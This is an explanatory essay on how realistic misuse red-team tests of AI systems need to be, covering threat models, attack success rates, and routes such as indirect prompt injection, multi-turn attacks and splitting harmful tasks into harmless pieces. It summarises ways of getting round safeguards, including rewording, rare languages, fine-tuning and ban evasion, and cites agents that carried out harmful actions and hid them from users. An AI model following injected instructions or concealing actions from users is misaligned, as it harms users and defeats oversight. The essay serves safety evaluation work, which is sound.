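# How Realistic Red-Team Tests of AI Misuse Need to Be

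## What a misuse red-team test measures and what "realistic" means

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it do what it should not. Much of the red teaming of AI systems concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, break into computers or make a weapon. Developers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), and banning accounts. A misuse red-team test should show whether these safeguards would hold against the people they are meant to stop.

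Suppose a tester writes 500 harmful requests, each in one blunt sentence such as "Write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank passwords", and pastes them one at a time into a company's chatbot. The chatbot refuses all 500. This result is useful, because a chatbot that answered half of these requests would have a problem that anybody could exploit. But it doesn't establish that the system is safe against misuse, because the test differed in at least three ways from what people who want to do harm actually do.

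One difference is that the tester tried each request once, while a fraudster who wants the email has a reason to keep trying. He can ask again, split the job into pieces, or look up methods others have posted. He may also have skills the tester lacks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists this mismatch among the blind spots of red teaming, noting that testers may fail to represent the group they stand in for, whether ordinary users or highly skilled malicious actors.

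Tests also differ in delivery route, the path by which an input reaches the model. The tester used the chat window, but the same model may also read uploaded files, web pages and the output of other software. In CSET's example, an app exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, and testing the language model alone will not reveal weaknesses that arise from these connections. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that red teams have to attack the whole application.

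The wording of a request matters too. Some real misusers state their purpose bluntly, but a refusal gives them a reason to rephrase. The fraudster can ask instead for a polite account notice of the kind banks really send. Rewording can work even when it hides nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. A fixed set of harmful requests with a count of refusals, often called a refusal benchmark, records only how a system reacts to the wording in that set.

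The tester can claim only that this version of the chatbot, used through this chat window, declined 500 requests with this exact wording, each sent once.

### The parts of a test

A base request is the plain harmful request that a test starts from. All 500 sentences in the example are base requests, and the tester sent them unaltered. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to answer a request its safeguards should block. Testers usually make one by changing a base request, for example by adding text to it or putting it into a code. A judge then decides whether the answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

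The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), a misleading name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate is a share of attack goals, not of attacks. A tester may make many attempts at one base request and, on a common way of counting, score the goal as achieved if any attempt works. The rate therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a request gets through one time in a hundred, the chance that it gets through at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. The figure 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which sampled 392 responses per request for one method and reported a success rate of 0.89, but sampled a single response per request for the other and reported 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues object that these rates measure different things, much as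 if a medical trial compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

Every test has a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version, with a probability distribution over base requests. The test of 500 requests has a threat model even though nobody wrote it down. Its attacker types each request once, in plain English, knows nothing about jailbreaks, and gives up when the chatbot refuses. Few people would say this is the attacker they worry about, which is a good reason to write threat models down.

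### From war games to chatbots

Verma and colleagues trace red teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. The simulations were meant to help planners anticipate Soviet threats. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the underlying ideas centuries further back, to warfare and religion. The practice later spread to airport security and to cybersecurity, where hackers try to break into a particular network or building on behalf of its defenders.

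*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI, mainly for AI-assisted hacking and for attacks on machine-learning systems, and listed the choice of threat model among the open questions. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

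The term "red teaming" lost some precision when people began applying it to AI. A break-in exercise has a specific target, and it is usually clear whether the red team got in. With a chatbot, someone first has to define what counts as a successful attack. At a CSET workshop on AI testing in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies broadly agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, and they acknowledged that no best practices for it existed.

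CSET singles out the confusion between red teaming and capability elicitation, which means testing a system to find out what it can do. In its early plans, the British government's AI Safety Institute described one kind of capability test, which measures how much more an AI system helps bad actors carry out harmful tasks than existing tools such as internet search do, a difference called uplift. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, also evaluates safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes these as the technical measures developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

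The 500 refusals are evidence only about the safeguards. A dangerous model with good safeguards and a harmless model with any safeguards could both produce this result. CSET suggests that tests of this sort include a version of the same model without safeguards. If that version writes a convincing fraud email and the guarded version declines, the safeguards made the difference. If the unguarded version can produce only nonsense, a jailbreak of the guarded one would not be much of a threat either.

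Red teams also differ in whether they want examples or numbers. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running a fixed suite of software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Chouldechova and colleagues call red teaming an "existence proof". To provide one, the tester doesn't need to resemble a real attacker. If she finds an input that defeats the safeguards, and the attackers in question could send it too, the weakness is real however she found it.

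A number has to meet a different standard, because people use it to draw conclusions about cases outside the test. Doctors use survival among the patients in a trial to estimate survival among future patients. Similarly, an attack success rate matters as an estimate of some quantity in the world, which statisticians call the estimand, such as the share of fraud attempts by members of the public that this chatbot would assist. The requests in the test therefore have to be representative of the requests outside it. The tester with 500 sentences produced neither an example nor a usable number. She did not search, since she never adjusted what she sent in light of the chatbot's responses, and she never said which population of requests her 500 represented.

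### Representative and conservative tests

People who ask for a realistic test may want one that is representative or one that is conservative. A test is representative if its attackers, routes and wording resemble those that the deployed system will meet. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) seem to want this in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, where they urge AI red teams to borrow cybersecurity's well-tried structure for emulating realistic adversaries. A test is conservative if its attackers are at least as strong as the real ones, whether or not they resemble them. Bengio and colleagues describe work closer to this, in which red teams design inputs for a particular system in order to find its worst-case behaviour.

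Bridge engineers need to consider both typical and extreme loads. They count the lorries that actually cross a bridge to predict how fast its road surface will wear. To certify that the bridge will stand, they test it with a heavier load than any lorry carries, and this load doesn't need to occur in real traffic.

Representative and conservative tests support different conclusions. If 2% of attempts succeed in a representative test, roughly 2% of real attempts should succeed, as long as attackers keep behaving as they do now. This rate is a poor guide to what a rare attacker who is far better than the rest could do, and that attacker may account for most of the danger from the gravest harms, such as biological weapons. If a strong team makes a serious attempt in a conservative test and fails, weaker attackers should mostly fail too. If the team succeeds, an attacker with the same advantages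 can succeed, but the test doesn't show whether an ordinary user could.

Conservative tests are harder to build than they sound, because an attacker's strength depends on several things, including skill, time and subject knowledge. A professional jailbreaker with one afternoon has more skill than a determined amateur but much less time. A panel of chemists knows what to ask for but may not know how to get it past a classifier. Calling a test with such testers conservative requires arguing that their advantage in one respect makes up for their disadvantage in another, and that argument can be wrong.

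A test can therefore understate the danger, as the 500 blunt requests probably do, but it can also overstate it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another research group had written to match the usage policies of large AI companies. That group reported that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, and with 80% or more in some categories. But many of the responses counted as failures were answers to acceptable questions. One request, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would not violate it in the other two.

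Giving testers too much access has a similar effect. Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they need. Anyone can type a jailbreak into an application, while attacks that tamper with a model's internals or its training data are more likely to come from insiders or state agencies. A team that works from a copy of the model's internals may find weaknesses that no customer could find. That access is appropriate if the threat model includes theft of the model, but the results are misleading if the test is meant to show what customers can do.

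The errors can also occur together. A test might use blunt wording, which makes the system look safer than it is, on partly harmless requests, which make it look more dangerous. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and readers can't tell from the final percentage which is larger.

### Why nobody can list the attacks

Testers of ordinary software also face more inputs than they can try, since even a simple web form accepts any string of characters. But the software handles those strings by rules that a programmer wrote. A tester can read the rules, sort the inputs into classes, try a few from each class, and expect a fix to work for the whole class.

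A language model takes free text in any language, over as many turns as the user likes, up to the length the system can read. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too many to test. Arguably the larger problem is that no known way of sorting requests into classes is reliable. A human reader would group a request in the past tense with the same request in the present tense, and a translation with its original, but safeguards do not always treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues report that a prompt in a language uncommon in the model's training data can sometimes bypass safeguards. So a refusal of one request is weak evidence that the model will refuse close variants of it. This also makes repairs harder, and Sinha and colleagues observe that AI systems often contain bugs that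 no patch can remove.

Testers choose what to test, and their choices determine what they can find. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse sets of adversarial prompts. They note that most such sets rely on English and conclude that risks also arise in exchanges that run over many turns or cross languages and cultures. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that the instructions an organiser gives the red team narrow the search further.

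This is why Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low. They point to earlier work in which bugs frequently escaped detection, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. The make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can also change what an exercise finds. A clean result may come from a strong system or from a weak search. We would expect 500 refusals out of 500 in either case, so more refusals of the same kind would do little to distinguish them. It would help more to know whether the same tester, with the same requests, would have found problems in a chatbot whose safeguards were already known to be poor.

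## Stating the claim and specifying the attacker

The tester with the 500 requests might have wanted to warn the company that somebody could get a fraud email out of its chatbot, or to tell a customer which of two chatbots is safer. She might have wanted to tell a regulator how much work the safeguards make for a fraudster, or how often fraudsters get what they want. A test that is realistic enough for one of these claims may be useless for another, so she needs to decide which claim she wants to make before she chooses testers and requests.

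### Four kinds of claim

To show that a failure is possible, a tester needs to produce it only once, using an input that a real attacker could have sent. If a tester who works for the company gets the model to write a fraud email by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation), she has shown that a dishonest employee could misuse the model, but not that a customer could.

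To support the claim that system A is safer than system B, both must be tested under the same threat model, with the same goals, number of attempts and standard of success. The comparison is then fair, but it may still not be relevant. In an invented example, chatbot A helps with 10% of requests for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords, and 40% of requests for romance-scam scripts. Chatbot B helps with 20% of each. If 80% of fraudsters' requests are for phishing and the rest are for romance scams, A helps with 16% of all requests and B with 20%, so A is safer. If only 40% are for phishing, A's rate rises to 28% and B's stays at 20%, so B is safer. Both comparisons treat the chatbots alike, but the results are opposite because each comparison assumes a different mix of requests.

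The claim that attackers need at least a certain amount of effort is harder to support. If a tester gets through in two hours, people with her skills need at most two hours. But evidence for a minimum comes only from attacks that failed in a conservative test, one where the testers are at least as capable as the attackers in question.

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, have often got this wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later attackers showed to be weaker than first reported. One cause is that a defence's inventors run one particular search for inputs that fool the model and credit the defence when that search fails. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a more powerful attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so an evaluation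 is incomplete if the defence seems to hold up better against the more powerful attacker. Likewise, if chatbot testers who know how the safeguards work succeed less often than testers who don't, the informed group has not searched well enough.

A claim that misuse succeeds a certain share of the time needs a representative test, with typical attackers as well as typical requests. Testers who are more skilled than typical attackers make the test less representative. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Attack Atlas* that a high success rate with specialised attacks can misrepresent the risk, which depends on how likely the deployed system is to face those attacks.

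### A threat model in three parts

Chouldechova and colleagues write a threat model as (*s*, *D*, *C*). A tester who specifies all three has told readers most of what they need to know.

The success criterion, *s*, takes a base request *P* and the system's response *R* and returns 1 if the response counts as a success and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution, *D*, gives the probability that an attacker's goal is a given base request. The conditions, *C*, cover everything else that governs the attack, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

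With these in place the tester can write down her estimand. If *L* is the system and *τ* is whatever the attacker does to disguise a request, the estimand for a single attempt is

*α* = Pr<sub>*P* ∼ *D*</sub>[*s*(*L*(*τ*(*P*)); *P*) = 1].

The estimand is the probability that the response achieves the attacker's goal when that goal is drawn at random from those attackers have, disguised, and sent once. If attackers get ten attempts, it becomes the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds.

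The criterion *s* compares the response with the base request *P*, not with the disguised version that the system received. For example, a fraudster who wants a phishing email might ask for a polite account notice. The text he gets looks harmless given what he typed, but it serves as the phishing email he wanted.

Nobody can observe *s* or *D* directly. Chouldechova and colleagues call *s* an "oracle" and suggest that, when a company's policy defines the harm, we think of it as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks the policy. The test substitutes a judge for *s* and a finite list of requests for *D*. Measurement validity is the extent to which the test, with these substitutes, measures the estimand. Mistakes by the judge and requests that aren't harmful both reduce it.

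Conceptual coherence concerns the estimands, the quantities that success rates are meant to estimate. Two success rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable and the comparison would support the claim that the tester wants to make. Neither accurate measurement nor a larger sample can make up for a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". She could measure that without error and still learn nothing about safety, and testing 50,000 requests instead of 500 would only narrow her margin of error.

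Suppose the attacker is a fraudster with few technical skills who uses a public chatbot. For *s*, the tester might count a response as a success if it contains a message that he could send to victims unedited, and if that message poses as a real organisation and gives the reader a reason to hand over money or a password. She could instead count any response that breaks the company's usage policy. That criterion is easier to apply, but it also counts answers that help nobody. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model that produces nonsensical code when asked for malware, which testers may record as a jailbreak although it poses no real threat.

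For *D*, she needs the fraudster's goals and their weights. He might want bank emails half the time, texts about unpaid delivery fees a quarter of the time, and replies that keep a victim talking the rest of the time. One existing test set includes a request for help creating a phishing website, which belongs in *D* only if people with his skills would attempt it. Someone who can't put a website online may never ask. The tester will rarely know the weights, but she can write down her guess and calculate the result under two or three other guesses as well. Doing this would have exposed the reversal between chatbots A and B.

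For *C*, she could specify that the attacker uses a free account in a web browser, writes requests in plain English, copies jailbreaks from public forums, works for one evening, and sends no more than thirty messages for each goal. Some of her choices matter a great deal.

### The attacker's attributes

Motive comes first because it determines which answers the attacker can use. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce one particular error, from untargeted attacks, which can produce any error. A prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot can use almost any outrageous answer, but someone who wants instructions for a particular weapon needs a correct answer about that weapon. A test that counts every prohibited answer as a success will therefore overstate how often the second attacker succeeds.

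Motive also determines when the fraudster would skip the AI system altogether. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a scenario, popular among researchers at the time, in which an attacker alters a stop sign very slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Altering the sign takes effort and expertise and may not work on a real car, whereas the attacker could easily knock it over and succeed every time. Similarly, the fraudster can copy an old scam email. If it works as well as anything the chatbot would write, the chatbot's refusals protect very few people.

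Measuring an attacker's effort by skill, money or time alone is risky, because each can partly replace the others. A person without skill, for example, may be able to hire or acquire it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Which attack took less effort depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or days. Apruzzese and colleagues also read 88 research papers on attacking and defending machine-learning systems, and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human labour.

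Testers tend to overlook the number of attackers, perhaps because they picture one person at a keyboard. Suppose each of 1,000 fraudsters independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a working jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, and that person can then post the jailbreak for the rest. A test that perfectly imitates a single fraudster would probably not find a jailbreak.

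An attacker may know anything from the product's name to its complete design. One who knows which languages a model handles poorly can try those. Attackers also learn from how the system reacts, though some systems reveal little. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which a message passes through several layers and the verdict doesn't come at once. The early layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that probe the system with many queries. An attacker can learn much more about which wording to change from a chatbot that refuses within seconds.

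In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that a test's assumptions should depend on the attacker's access to the model. If he can only send inputs and read outputs, which researchers call black-box access, the test should limit his queries. A real company may ban him or fix the weakness while he is still working, so an attack that sends thousands of openly harmful requests would not get far. If he has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, the test should assume that he can fine-tune the model, or train it further on his own examples. A few rounds of fine-tuning are generally enough to break the safeguards. Both points seem right, although Wang and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells red teaming and would gain if customers adopted the more elaborate tests they recommend, including tests of long conversations and of AI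 agents.

A query limit is only as strict as bans are hard to get around. If a fraudster can open a new account with a new email address, a ban delays him by two minutes, and a test that stops at the first ban will underestimate him. If the company checks identity documents, a ban may end his attempt. A company that exempts its testers' accounts from bans should at least record when it would have banned them.

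Researchers often take a model whose weights are public and search for prompts that get past its refusals. An attacker who has the weights and wants harmful answers has no reason to do this, because fine-tuning is easier, unless his real target is another model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on a different system and then sent to the target. A prompt search on a public model is a realistic step in a transfer attack, and the test should then measure success on the target.

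### Strong attackers or likely ones

At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, participants from industry repeatedly told the academics that "real attackers guess". Much academic work at the time used gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would shift a model's output. Calculating them exactly requires access to the model's internals. To check whether criminals use gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved them. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

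This is decent evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. A successful attack may also never reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation for network intrusion detectors, citing Apruzzese and colleagues without adding a new search.

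Practitioners conclude that testing should start with attacks that are easy and likely. Rawat and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, argue that nobody can cover every attack and that defenders gain more by concentrating on the likely ones. They make an exception for unlikely attacks with severe consequences, which organisations still need to evaluate for regulatory and ethical reasons. The exception is broader than those reasons suggest, because expected harm can also justify testing for unlikely attacks. In fraud, the many low-effort attempts probably do most of the damage, but in other areas a rare, capable attacker may account for most of the danger.

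Those who want red teams to simulate strong attackers usually have catastrophic misuse in mind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) urged the American government to recommend "adversary simulation" for such misuse, with realistic imitations of well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries. An attack that takes an expert a month to discover may also take everyone else a minute to copy, so a developer would want a red team to find it before it spreads online. Attackers also adapt to defences. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates this with a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If the defender blocks one shift, the attacker uses the next, and after all 26 he can turn to other ways of scrambling the alphabet, of which there are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Carlini concludes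 that somebody has to attack a defence after its design is final. A test that only replays last year's low-effort attacks doesn't do this, however common those attacks were.

The older dispute over image classifiers shows how a test can seem very strict and still be unrealistic. Gilmer and colleagues criticise more than fifty papers in which the attacker is given a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small numerical limit, often so small that people can't see the change. The attacker may know everything about the model. But Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

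Gilmer and colleagues then tested a leading defence for pictures of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under its own rules, but it failed every time when the attacker could change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked well, and took no knowledge of the model and a median of six attempts.

The supposedly strong attacker therefore knew more than any real one but couldn't make changes that a child could make with a pen. A test is conservative only if its attacker can do everything the real attackers can do. A chatbot test can fail in the same way if an expert team spends a month calculating strings of gibberish that confuse the model but never tries telling it a polite lie. The gibberish may not reach the deployed model, since some companies filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability. A tester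 who knows that the deployed system has such a filter should either run it during the test or exclude improbable text from the attacks.

In the same paper, Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others' argument that a model that makes more mistakes should be easier to attack. He replied that for security the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also thought it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is always present or that one never is. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a defended model made more errors than an undefended one on ordinary pictures but fewer under attack. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

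For most chatbots, it makes sense to run cheap attacks first, whatever the harm. If a copied jailbreak works, the developer has found something to fix without an expert team. If the cheap attacks fail, whether to hire a strong team depends on the harm and the claim the developer wants to make. A company needs a strong team to claim that its model will not help a well-funded group build a weapon, but has little use for one if it wants to report how often fraudsters succeed.

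### Guidance from the British and American institutes

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards, which set out five steps for developers. Developers first state what the safeguards must achieve. They can do this by turning a rule for users into a requirement, so that "Users may not commit cyber attacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from committing cyber attacks with the model". The institute says it is also valuable to name the threat actors and assumptions.

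Apruzzese and colleagues observe that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so no safeguard can meet a requirement that doesn't specify the attacker. For the fraud case, a red team could test the requirement that a person without programming skills, using free accounts and published jailbreaks, cannot get a usable phishing message in one evening.

Next, developers list their safeguards. The institute sorts them into system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour from the model, access safeguards, which keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. These categories help in interpreting results, because if testers' accounts can't be banned, for example, their success rate measures only the system safeguards. The institute leaves out protection against model theft, so a developer worried about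 stolen weights needs a separate analysis.

The developer then gathers evidence, which may come from red teams, fixed sets of requests or automated attacks, and brings in outsiders to collect or assess it. Because new jailbreaks appear, the developer also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it writes a justification for why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In May 2025 the institute published an example of such a justification with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

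The American counterpart is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March. A March 2026 update to Werner's article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls it a draft. The voluntary guidelines set seven objectives: identify the misuse risks, plan how to manage them, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk of each deployment, reduce that risk before deploying, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose what the developer has done.

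In the second draft, NIST treats misuse risk as partly a product of malicious actors' motives, resources and constraints, so a developer can't assess it from the model alone. NIST also counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and notes that bad actors may have other tools that serve them better. The fraudster with a folder of old scam emails is one example. The second draft also has new appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse.

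In its comments on NIST's first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) said that red teams should include subject experts, learn the common ways around safeguards, and work in realistic deployment environments. NIST acknowledges in its second draft that such realism is hard to achieve. An organisation may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge that a malicious actor has, and some kinds of imitation would be dangerous or unethical, such as making a volatile substance or harming real people. Even in the fraud test, testers cannot ethically send the chatbot's phishing emails to real pensioners to see who pays, so they have to decide in some other way whether the emails would have worked.

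## Choosing the routes by which inputs reach the system

In the fraud test above, the attacker types into a chat window. Suppose the company also sells an email assistant, built on the same model, that reads a customer's inbox, opens attachments and sends replies. A fraudster can still open an account and ask for a phishing message. He can also email somebody else's assistant, hoping it will follow instructions hidden in the email. A test that uses only typed requests would not show whether that works.

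### Model, product and system

Wang and colleagues distinguish three things a red team might test. A model is the trained neural network. A product is an application built on a model, such as a financial analysis agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). A system is a product and the setting in which it is used, including monitoring, engineering staff and users. In Scale AI's example, the system includes both an educational app and the university student who uses it.

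The system built around a model can make misuse easier or harder. A model that only writes text can't leak a customer list, but it may be able to once somebody connects it to an inbox. If the product has a memory that carries information between conversations, something an attacker plants today may take effect next week. But a classifier may block a phishing email that the model writes, and staff who notice a run of such requests may ban the account. So testing the model alone doesn't show whether customers can misuse the product. Wang and colleagues cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which examined the model and ignored its deployment.

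The difference matters particularly when one company makes the model and another builds on it. The second company can't rely on the first company's test results, because those tests didn't include the tools it has added.

### Typed messages and long conversations

Wang and colleagues want red teams to give priority to long conversations, although a single typed message takes the least effort and is the natural attack to start with. They argue that filters now catch single-message attacks fairly easily, and that models trained to withstand them remain highly vulnerable to attacks over many turns.

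Much of the concern about long conversations goes back to a 2024 study by Scale AI. According to *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), people who attacked models over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, even where automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates. Because the multi-turn attacks were also carried out by people rather than programs, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the length of the conversation. Human labellers of attacks generated by *FERRET* (2026), an automated red-teaming framework, counted 27.4% successes among 1,000 examples and 6% among single-turn examples. These were different samples of attacks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

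Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, kept more things equal by using the same 50 harmful biology questions throughout and allowing each attack twelve calls to the target model per question. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, between 1.3% and 18.7% under three single-message attacks, and 13.0% under a multi-turn attack. The multi-turn attack beat the best single-message attack on only one of seven models, by less than two percentage points. Using the twelve calls for fresh attempts therefore usually worked at least as well as using them for one conversation. However, the multi-turn attack was automated, and skilled people might make better use of a conversation.

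*APort Vault* (2026) suggests that averages may hide which attacks work better in conversation. The experiment counted how often a payment agent made transfers that its rules didn't permit. Across six categories of attack, single messages produced 10 such transfers in about 36,600 attempts, and conversations produced 130 in about 34,900. But 112 of the 130 came from one category, attacks that relied on forged receipts. Single messages in that category produced only one transfer in about as many attempts. The other five categories together produced 9 transfers from single messages and 18 from conversations. A tester who reported only that conversations succeeded about fourteen times as often would send the developer looking for a general weakness, when most of the transfers came from conversations that used forged receipts.

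A red team may leave out multi-turn conversations without intending to. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found that tools built around a fixed set of prompts may be unable to test exchanges over several turns. Starting every test in a fresh session also excludes attacks that depend on the product's memory.

### Files, images and speech

A person who uploads a file to a chatbot may be an attacker who has put a request inside it, or an innocent user whose file someone else has tampered with. A test limited to typed text covers neither case. It may also overrate a classifier that checks what the user types but not the text inside a scanned page. An attacker could also split an attack between an image and the accompanying text. *FERRET* cites earlier work in which combining different kinds of input made a jailbreak more effective.

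Wang and colleagues say that tone, accent, sarcasm, background noise, interruptions and switching between languages might each change how a voice assistant treats a spoken request. They object to converting written attacks into synthetic speech because it leaves most of these out. They give reasons but no success rates, so testers can't use their paper to estimate how much they would miss by skipping speech. If the product accepts voice, testers should at least have some people speak the requests aloud.

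### Text that the system fetches for itself

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The user is often the victim and may have made an ordinary request. A red team that only plays malicious users will therefore miss these attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. Testing only through chat would have greatly understated how vulnerable these agents were, because direct attacks through chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8%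 for indirect ones.

Indirect attacks are not always more dangerous than direct ones. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested another set of agent tasks with an automated attacker that revised its attempts after each failure. Direct misuse succeeded on 73.1% of tasks and indirect injection on 49.4%, the opposite order from the competition. The two studies used different agents, tasks and attackers, and the competition divided successes by sessions, while Kang and colleagues divided them by tasks. The order within each study is evidence about that study's agents, but a tester can't use it to decide which route to skip on her own product.

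In a second competition, limited to indirect attacks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid this from the user in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below 27.1%, but the criterion was stricter and the scenarios were new, so we cannot read the drop as progress.

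Even within indirect injection, the success rate depended on what the agent was doing. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that called software tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer by looking at its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the rate was higher for computer use (16.2%) than for tools (8.9%). The most effective tactics also mostly differed between settings.

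Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation so far and told them exactly which action to aim for. Because real attackers usually know less, Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This seems too strong, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners and people trying out ideas. A skilled attacker with less information could still do better than the average participant.

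### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocuous, then combine the answers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices or audit logs, around ordinary business software. They gave each task to seven agents in two forms, once as a single prompt and once in pieces, six on average. They cleared the conversation after each piece, as if every piece came from a different account.

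Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the harmful tasks when given them whole, and between 42.7% and 68.3% when the tasks were divided. The seventh agent refused few of the whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%. When an agent failed at a divided task, it was usually because it couldn't operate the software, so more capable agents may fail less often. Kothamasu and colleagues also tried a weak model whose refusals had been removed. It accepted all 253 whole tasks and completed none, so an attacker could not have used that model instead.

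Two features of Kothamasu and colleagues' design probably enlarge the gap. They chose tasks that divide well, and many harmful tasks may not. They also sent the whole tasks without a jailbreak, and a competent one might have closed part of the gap. Brown and colleagues tested both splitting and jailbreaks. For GPT-5, two versions of the splitting attack reached 45.3% and 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they reached 52.8% and 65.6%, compared with 67.3% for the best jailbreak. Splitting seems to help most against models that are otherwise good at refusing. The questions were multiple choice, though, so some of the right answers may have been guesses.

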